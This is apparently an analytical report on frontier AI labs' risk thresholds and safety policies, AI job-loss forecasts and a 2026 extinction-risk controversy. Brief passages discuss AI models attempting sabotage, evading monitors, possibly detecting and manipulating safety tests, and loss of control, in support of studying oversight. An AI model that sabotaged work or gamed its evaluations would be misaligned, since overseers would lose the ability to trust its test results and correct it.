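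When a company describes risk in words rather than numbers, outsiders cannot tell how much risk it accepts. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels". In a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, it called that risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and by August 2026 it had raised its rating of a similar risk from "very low" to "low". On its policy page, Anthropic says its risk reports "quantify risk", but these ratings are words, and the test with NATO officers showed that readers can attach widely different probabilities to them.

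### The case for a numerical limit

Other dangerous industries do put numbers on acceptable risk. Aviation regulators require that a failure likely to destroy an airliner have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a guideline of no more than one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Such a figure can be checked against experience. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the guideline allows.

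In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued for limits on risk itself, such as a maximum increase in the probability that criminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage. They considered these limits more principled than capability thresholds, because such limits directly set how much risk is too much, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those thresholds.

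Suppose 100 people a year try to start a pandemic, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding without AI. The total risk is about 1 in 10,000 a year. If society allows AI to add another 1 in 10,000, a model may at most double each person's chance, and the lab should set its capability threshold at that point. But if 1,000 people a year try, the same limit allows each person's chance to rise by only 10 percent. Nobody knows how many people try, so the resulting threshold could be badly wrong. Still, the lab has to state its guess to do the calculation, and others can then dispute it.

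In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that companies calculate the probability of losing control of the AI they build. He called this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project. Some of the project's scientists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The Guardian's report on Tegmark's proposal misstated the figure as one in three million, about nine times smaller. The physicist Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical work, maintained that igniting the atmosphere had been impossible.

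Tegmark and three colleagues tried to test part of the question experimentally in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in four games and modelled how the results depend on the gap in ability. They measured the gap in Elo points, the rating units used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. With a 400-point gap, supervision succeeded about 52 percent of the time in a debating game and about 9 percent in a war game.

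Tegmark put the Compton constant above 90 percent for a race to build AGI. The games support some pessimism about supervision, but deriving that figure from them requires a lot of judgement about how real companies would behave. Bethe and his colleagues could calculate whether a fireball would lose energy faster than fusion produced it. No comparable theory exists for losing control of AI, so for now a company's Compton constant would be mostly an estimate based on expert judgement, with some experimental support.

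### What one in a million would demand

If a regulator limited the risk of human extinction from the whole AI industry to one in a million a year, Hubinger's estimate of about 1 percent a year would be 10,000 times the limit. Even the median superforecaster estimate in the 2022 tournament, 0.38 percent by 2100, would average about 50 times the limit.

The labs might reply that these are only opinions, and that nothing terrible has happened so far. If the true risk is p a year, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a risk above one in a million with 95 percent confidence, the labs would need a clean record long enough that

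(1 − 0.000001)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3,000,000 years

ChatGPT came out four years ago. Four years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a risk above 53 percent a year. They are even weaker evidence about future models, which will be more capable than the ones used in those years.

Aircraft engineers estimate the probability of a crash by testing components separately and multiplying their failure probabilities, which avoids a billion hours of testing. If a crash requires three independent systems to fail, and each fails once in a thousand hours, all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. An AI company could try the same method. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to attempt serious sabotage, monitors to miss it, and staff to fail to stop the damage afterwards. If each has a probability of 1 in 100 in a given year, the product is one in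 a million. About 300 tests without a miss would be enough to show that monitors miss fewer than 1 in 100 attempts, which seems feasible.

But the tests have to resemble real conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, in which case 300 clean results could be very weak evidence. The three failures are also unlikely to be independent. A model that can fool the monitors might fool the staff too. If staff fail half the time once the monitors have failed, the risk is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 50 in a million.

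The analysis might also be wrong, as Toby Ord and two colleagues pointed out in a 2010 paper about risks from particle accelerators. Suppose a lab calculates a risk of 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious mistake, and the risk is 1 in 100 if it does. The possible mistake alone adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million. To meet the limit, a lab would need to be extremely sure of its reasoning in a field where, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, nobody has a reliable basis for such estimates.

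Nobody can show that the industry exceeds this limit, either, so the limit's effect depends on who has the burden of proof. Developers would have to stop building frontier models if they had to prove safety, as aircraft makers do, while the limit would change nothing if regulators had to prove danger. This is probably the best argument for Koessler and colleagues' compromise, which uses a number to guide decisions without requiring anyone to prove it.

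### Dropping the pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It explained that it had expected tests to show a model clearly crossing a threshold, which would help persuade others to act, but the results were too ambiguous to make a strong public case. It also said that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Anthropic doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

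The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In one, it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the other, all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. In April the company clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, which is a weaker assurance than a duty to pause.

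Competition was an explicit reason for easing safety restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to admit this publicly and to check that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk.

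The argument is that a careful company can make things worse by stopping. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if a careful lab and a careless one both continue, and 11 percent if only the careless one does. The careful lab should then keep going, even if both risks were ten times smaller, because the decision depends on the difference between them. But every lab can consider itself the careful one. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, whenever such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

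### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress was the next to cause difficulty. In the February version, a model would cross it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. The two can differ because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

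Anthropic had already been struggling to rule out such thresholds. In February, it admitted that doing so for its model Claude Opus 4.6 required more subjective assessments than it would like. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to its small sample, its coarse questions and their framing. Critics had raised much the same objections to the extinction surveys.

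By the summer, the measured acceleration was almost exactly at the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put it at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

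METR's review was part of an 11-week study of Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. But the speedup estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. Because the range extends both above and below the threshold of 2, it can't establish whether the speedup reached that threshold.

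Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November for its planned sale of shares. Its reason, quoted by Zinner, was "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not what it had observed from current models. The day before, Anthropic had written that it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy, by then in a later version, applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling.

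That wording makes sense because by the time benchmark results show faster progress, the research behind them has already happened. Anthropic admitted in an earlier filing that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But the wording also leaves outsiders unable to check the decision. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered forecasts for future models, and Anthropic said it made them to avoid helping other developers.

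Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. Its plans include keeping central records of all critical AI development, having AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and publishing risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had already stopped taking such policies literally. He expects labs to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed one even if it technically hasn't.

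### What drove the policies

Anthropic published its first policy less than four months after the extinction statement, but the timing alone doesn't show that the warnings prompted it. The British government was also asking companies for such policies ahead of its November 2023 summit, and Anthropic wrote that it had published its own partly because it wanted all frontier developers to adopt one. The warnings may have contributed indirectly, since public alarm probably helped bring about the summit. Anthropic credits its own example for the similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted.

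Regulation had a clearer effect later. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. Those rules now shape the frameworks in turn. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the EU's code of practice specifies. Securities law may have mattered too. Zinner found no separate announcement of Anthropic's November decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors learned of it from a document that must disclose the company's risks.

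Test results explain the safeguards against bioweapons, and competition explains much of the February 2026 change. Extinction estimates rarely appear among the stated reasons for either. Private estimates may still explain why Anthropic wanted a safety framework at all, since its founders worried about catastrophe long before 2023.

Public estimates do not appear to have determined how strict the policies were. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause even though AI Impacts' median had not fallen between 2016 and 2023, and the median at the Summit on Existential Security was 25 percent in the same month that Anthropic dropped it.

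## Job-loss forecasts for language models, 2023 to 2026

The frontier labs' safety frameworks put no number on the chance of catastrophe, but people at those labs have been more willing to give numbers about jobs. The first well-known estimates appeared in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 80 percent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19 percent could have at least half affected. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. In the same month, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation.

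### Scoring exposure

Both figures measure exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a technology could perform or speed up. Frey and Osborne had asked whether machines could do a whole occupation. Eloundou and colleagues instead scored the 19,265 separate tasks in the O*NET database, using three classes:

- E0 means that a language model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1 means that a chatbot alone could at least halve the time a person needs, at the same quality.
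- E2 means that a chatbot alone couldn't do that, but software built on top of one could.

The 19 percent headline depends heavily on how one counts E2 tasks, which rely on software that mostly didn't exist yet. Suppose a job has 20 equally important tasks, with 4 in E1, 8 in E2 and 8 in E0. Its exposure is 20 percent (4/20) if only E1 counts, 40 percent (8/20) if each E2 task counts as half, and 60 percent (12/20) if E2 counts in full. The headline uses the half weight, under which 19 percent of workers have more than half of their tasks exposed. That share is 3 percent if only E1 counts and up to 49 percent if E2 counts in full.

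People rated about 2,000 kinds of work activity and some of the tasks, and GPT-4 separately rated all the tasks. The two agreed about 81 percent of the time on whether a task belonged in E1. This is not far above the roughly 75 percent expected by chance, given that each put only about 15 percent of tasks in E1. Agreement was much better when E1 and E2 were counted together. The human raters mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to, and barbers came out with reasonably high exposure.

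Hatzius and colleagues judged that AI could do 13 of the 39 types of work activity in O*NET, up to level 4 on a 7-point scale of difficulty. They assumed that it couldn't automate jobs with a lot of outdoor or physical work. On this basis, they estimated that AI could automate a quarter of current work in the US and 18 percent worldwide. The US share ranged from 6 percent in construction to 46 percent in office administration. The headline figure of 300 million jobs is a sum of such fractions. For example, four people who could each hand a quarter of their work to AI count as one full-time job, even if all four stay employed.

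### From exposed to eliminated

Neither estimate is a forecast of how many people will lose their jobs. Eloundou and colleagues didn't distinguish between tasks where AI helps a worker and tasks where it replaces one, and they didn't predict when anyone would adopt the technology.

A law firm might have four paralegals who each work 40 hours a week and spend half that time on exposed tasks. If AI halves the time those tasks take, each paralegal saves 10 hours. The firm can then do the same work with three paralegals, or keep all four and take on a third more cases. The exposure score is the same either way. The outcome depends on how many more clients would come if legal work got cheaper, and O*NET has no data on that.

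The Goldman report assumed "for illustration" that AI would replace jobs with at least half of their tasks exposed and complement those with 10 to 49 percent exposed. Under that assumption, AI would replace 7 percent of US employment, complement 63 percent and leave 30 percent unaffected. The report also noted that new occupations had historically made up for jobs lost to automation.

Three days later, SHRM's *300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block?* (2023) opened by telling personnel managers that Goldman's economists predicted 300 million jobs "could be eliminated", though it later mentioned the new jobs. Silicon Republic's headline, *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts* (2023), also turned exposure into replacement. Goldman's wording made this easy, because its summary also says that AI could "substitute up to one-fourth of current work". "Exposed" is also an unfortunate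 word for a neutral measure, since people are usually exposed to something bad.

### Amodei's forecast

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

The article gives no model or calculation behind these numbers, so they are best read as one person's judgement. Amodei's reasoning is roughly that AI models keep getting better at office work and companies are building agents that can carry out whole tasks on their own, so employers will move from using AI to help staff to using it to replace them. He thought this shift could take "as little as a couple of years or less". Employers would first stop advertising new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and then replace the people who remain.

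Axios added that scores of chief executives were working out how to replace workers with AI, and listed layoffs at Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike. Layoffs are weak evidence, because large companies cut staff for many reasons. Anthropic's own usage data at the time showed that people mainly used AI to help with their work, not to do it for them, so the forecast change had mostly not begun.

The two halves of the forecast also fit together less well than they seem to. According to Anthropic's later *What will our economic future look like?*, about 62 percent of US workers do knowledge work. So of every 100 people in the labour force, about 4 are unemployed and 60 have white-collar jobs. Raising unemployment to 10 percent takes 6 more lost jobs. If those are half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, 12 of the 60 must be entry-level, which is plausible. Raising it to 20 percent takes 16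 lost jobs, so 32 of the 60 would have to be entry-level. Both calculations assume that nobody who loses a job finds another. The upper end of the range therefore seems to require heavy losses among experienced workers too, or a general recession.

Like the older estimates, this one lost its qualifiers when others repeated it. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, describes his forecast as the possible loss of "half of white-collar jobs", with unemployment reaching 20 percent. It omits the words "entry-level", the lower end of the range and the time limit. Half of all white-collar jobs would be 30 of the 100, so unemployment would rise well above 20 percent unless many of the people who lost them found other work.

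Amodei's own account has also changed, as the business journalist Nick Lichtenberg describes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (2026). In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. In June he again argued that lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

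### Warning or advertisement?

Alongside the forecast, Axios reported that critics tell Amodei he is "just hyping it up". He gave the interview after spending the day on stage promoting his company's latest models. A claim that AI will soon do the work of half the junior staff is a warning to those workers, but it also promotes AI to their employers. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, made a harsher version of this complaint a year later. Its article *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) describes "gleeful pronouncements of job destruction from AI CEOs", which other companies then used to justify layoffs.

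Amodei said he was warning people because the makers of the technology have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He thought lawmakers and workers weren't paying attention, and that even a warning would leave workers slightly better off. Fortune (2026) quoted him in June as denying that he wanted to be a "prophet of doom" and saying that he wanted governments and companies to have the best chance to adapt. He also suggested taxing perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, and acknowledged that this wasn't in his economic interest.

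The tax proposal is only modest evidence of sincerity, since it costs Anthropic nothing until a government adopts it. Anthropic later let its own economist publish a finding that undercut the forecast, which is better evidence. But a milder message can sell AI too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported the softer line on 5 May 2026, the day of an Anthropic briefing on financial services in New York. Banks may well prefer to hear that AI makes their analysts ten times as productive. Either message could serve the company, so we can't infer from its commercial interest which one Amodei believes. Neither that interest nor his belief shows whether the forecast is right.

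### What Anthropic had already started

Some of Anthropic's economic research came before the forecast and so cannot be credited to it. The Anthropic Economic Index, which records the kinds of work people use the company's Claude models for, began in February 2025, three months before the interview. Amodei told Axios that he had already set up both the index and an Economic Advisory Council to inform the debate.

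Anthropic announced the Economic Futures Program a month after the forecast. SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic initiative will fund research into the economic impact of AI* (2025) reports that it offered academics grants of $10,000 to $50,000. Anthropic also promised policy forums and an expansion of the index to track changes over time. A month is a short time to design such a programme, so Anthropic was probably already planning it before the forecast. Amodei presumably held his view before he told a journalist, and the same worry could have led to both the programme and the interview.

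In June 2026 Anthropic committed $200 million to an Economic Futures Research Fund, 4,000 times the size of the largest grants from the year before. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the fund as an evolution of the 2025 programme. Amodei published an essay on job losses at the same time, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published that month opens with evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in exposed occupations, rather than with Amodei's forecast.

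Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) gives priority to testing interventions, such as ways to help people through a job change, so the fund is less about measurement than its name suggests. This is a sensible use of the money if the forecast proves even partly right, because trials of retraining or income support take years.

A company that pays for research on the damage its own product may do has a conflict of interest. Gamboa (2026) covered a related $150 million fellowship programme in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*, and the headline also quotes the line "The fox can't guard the henhouse". A narrower problem is that the index covers only Claude, so it can miss work people do with other companies' models.

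### An economist disagrees with his boss

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, summarised 18 months of the company's research in a post on X. He wrote that so far "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and it had not risen more among people whose jobs include many tasks that Claude automates than among other workers.

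McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are uneven. No occupation in O*NET has all its tasks handled by Claude, and people who know their field well get better results from it and recover more easily from its mistakes. According to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), he also found workers weren't changing occupations any faster than before. He saw weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs, but thought it hard to separate from the effects of the post-pandemic slowdown, tighter monetary policy and remote work.

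McCrory was describing the present and Amodei the next few years, so this doesn't directly contradict the forecast. But McCrory also wrote that he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. If both are right, all of the rise Amodei described would have to happen in the last three years of his range.

### Three scenarios and no odds

In September 2026 Anthropic's economists published a model instead of another forecast. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, start from assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity and how often it replaces workers. When AI takes over tasks in knowledge work, some workers have to move to other occupations. A software engineer may need a long time to become an electrician, and unemployment rises in the meantime. The main results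 for 2030 are:

| Scenario | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | up 0.1 points | 59.4% |
| Substantial | +8.3% | 4.6% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | +32% | nearly 12% | 45.2% |

The unemployment rates for the second and third scenarios come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Even the extreme scenario, in which nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed, barely reaches Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent. Anthropic thinks this scenario would probably require self-improving AI that businesses adopt quickly.

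The model may understate job losses because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics and the further job losses that can follow when people who are out of work spend less. Some of the economists who reviewed a draft, however, doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better described as a thought experiment.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Readers get all of the method and no single number, which is nearly the reverse of a headline estimate. The disadvantage is that such a wide set of scenarios can hardly turn out wrong. But anyone who expects 20 percent unemployment can now enter their assumptions into Anthropic's online version of the model and see what they imply. When the company used the median answers of 10,980 US adults as inputs, the result was close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment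 around 5 percent. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who expects the technology to advance very fast but spread through the economy more slowly.

Almost all of the difference between the model's three scenarios appears after 2027, so McCrory's finding for 2026 is to be expected under any of them.

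### What the employment data show

The strongest evidence of an effect on jobs comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data on millions of US workers from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026. They found no widespread job loss, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

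The 19 percent is a gap between two groups of occupations, but it could easily become the next misread headline if readers take it to mean that 19 percent of these jobs have disappeared. After November 2022, employment of young workers fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. If both groups start at 100, they end at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19 percent less than 110. Roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

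In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists give reasons to suspect that AI caused the gap and reasons to doubt it. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier and kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. It remains when they leave out technology companies, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before most people had used generative AI. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

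Most other evidence is less alarming. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab, writing for Brookings, found that the shares of American workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely changed in the three years after ChatGPT's release. The Roosevelt Institute found a slowdown even in seasonal jobs for teenagers, which AI hardly affects.

Statistics Canada's results also point to a wider cause. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that, up to December 2025, employment generally grew whether or not a job was exposed to AI. In November 2026 the agency published a study of young people, and MoneySense reported its main finding under the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. If the same is true in the US, comparing more and less exposed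 jobs is the right method, because a general slowdown affects both groups. But the comparison doesn't help if exposed jobs are more sensitive to the slowdown for some other reason.

Genre and Parpais report a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 companies from early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and companies expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Of these sources, only this survey looks ahead, as Amodei did, and it comes from the employers who will make the decisions. They expect a much smaller effect than the loss of half of entry-level jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that studies can't yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and companies still make only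 modest use of AI.

### Did the forecast improve measurement?

The exposure scores of 2023 were more useful for measurement than the forecast of 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* to decide which jobs count as exposed, and Brookings describes several other prominent studies that combine exposure or usage data with employment records. Readers could learn little about their own jobs from the 80 percent and 19 percent headlines, but the underlying scores let other researchers test what was happening. These scores are becoming dated, however, because they reflect what people expected of language models in 2023. If some jobs in the less exposed group are now highly exposed, comparing the two groups will understate the effect of AI.

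Measurement that exists because of Amodei's forecast is harder to find. Anthropic's index came before it. The Stanford group first reported the gap for young workers in August 2025, less than three months after the interview, and says it created its new monthly dashboard because it is unsure whether the gap will grow. The forecast did give people a claim to check against the data, as SIEPR and Lichtenberg both do. It may also have helped enlarge Anthropic's research budget, but Amodei runs the company, so nobody can separate the forecast's influence from that of his other beliefs.

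The deadline is May 2030, so it's too early to call the forecast wrong. The fastest version has already failed, since unemployment was 4.2 percent a year after the interview. If the gap for young workers keeps widening by 4 percentage points a year, it will be about 35 percent by the deadline, which is serious but less than half. The gap may not widen steadily, though. Amodei expected a sudden change, and US unemployment rose from about 5 to 10 percent in two years during the recession that began in 2007.

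Amodei also said only that AI "could" do this and never gave a probability, so nobody will be able to score the forecast even after its deadline. If unemployment is 5 percent in 2030, he can say either that it was only a possibility or that the warning worked.

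## The extinction estimate of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the AI industry. He had trained AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

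Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and personally estimated a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within the next decade. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company wasn't clearly on track to do so.

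Both men claimed less than many readers thought. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon didn't call the companies' safety work fake. Coxon thought it was inadequate given the pressure to compete, and that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but feared that a race would force it to.

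Hubinger's estimate was about superintelligence, which nobody has built. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that he considers current models low-risk. The 2026 International AI Safety Report likewise found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, as *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) notes. Hubinger's estimate is therefore mostly a forecast of how capable AI will become in the next ten years and how badly people will handle it.

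### Why a familiar number shocked people

AI researchers had been sharing p(doom) estimates since long before ChatGPT, and 10 percent was an ordinary one. Geoffrey Hinton had said 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk about 20 percent, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei 25 percent for things going "really, really badly". People who resigned earlier had given similar warnings. But Coxon's post got over 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and about 1 million in two days for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026.

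Hinton had left Google before he spoke freely, and a departing employee might be exaggerating or have a grudge. Hubinger, by contrast, still ran the team whose job was to solve the problem. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that earlier departures had mostly embarrassed OpenAI, while Anthropic had a reputation as the careful company.

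The time limit also made the risk personal. People usually quote Hinton's and Amodei's figures without a date, but Hubinger's estimate covered a decade, so a child who started school in September 2026 would still be at school when that decade ended.

The lack of a plan may have mattered even more. Someone who hears "10 percent" can assume that experts are reducing the risk, but Hubinger, who was one of those experts, said they didn't yet know how.

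Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. This is fairer than the 2023 comparison with a plane whose engineers expected a crash, because it concerns future aircraft and quotes the person responsible for safety. But it shares that comparison's main weakness. A 10 percent p(doom) inside an AI lab can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty", as Axios puts it, and isn't an engineering estimate.

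The public had also become more receptive. Lichtenberg notes that data centres weren't a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023. Opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71 percent of Americans opposed having one built nearby. In his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that conditions were wrong for earlier warnings to spread, and that this changed over the summer as AI agents hacked real companies. He also notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, and suspects that Coxon asked safety campaigners to amplify his post, but doubts that anyone expected it to spread so far.

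It's unclear how much the number contributed to the reaction. The widely quoted lines of Coxon's post contain no percentage, so a warning can reach 100 million views without one. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent didn't have a comparable effect, which suggests that a number alone isn't enough. Axios wrote that the warning became "vastly more explosive" after Hubinger's reply, but besides a number, the reply contained a confirmation from inside the company and an admission that there was no plan. Researchers could measure the number's effect by showing randomly chosen people the reply with or without the percentage and comparing their reactions.

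Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade of the kind Kuran and Sunstein described. Such a cascade can start from something as arbitrary as which accounts share a post first, which would explain why Sharma's warning got about a hundredth of the attention that Coxon's rather similar one did.

As the estimate spread, people changed its details. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but then describes the prediction as one about 2030, which is closer to Coxon's deadline. A 10 percent risk by the end of 2030 would be more than twice as high per year as a 10 percent risk within a decade. Briefly's *Shut It Down* describes Hubinger as a former Anthropic researcher, although his statement was newsworthy partly because he still worked there.

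### Sincere alarm, marketing or a guess

There is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said. Anthropic employees must stay six months to receive their shares, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, but he had accused it of the same recklessness. Even Lambert, who considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, thinks that Coxon meant well and that a substantial group of lab employees hold similar views.

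Other researchers soon backed him. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Hinton thought 10 percent was "not unreasonable".

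This agreement shows that the worry is common at Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence for the number than it seems. Anthropic was founded by people who feared AI catastrophe, and it attracts employees who share that fear. In AI Impacts' survey of a wider group of AI researchers, seniority made little difference to estimates. Lambert thinks working at the labs distorts people's judgement, and describes employees as having "a religious energy". That is an outsider's impression, but it is another reason not to treat the colleagues' opinions as independent.

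Some people suspected marketing because Anthropic was preparing to go public within weeks, in an offering that Axios reported could value it at $2 trillion. As with Amodei's jobs forecast, a warning about how powerful a product is can also advertise it. Karpf (2026) mentions in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market for its technology.

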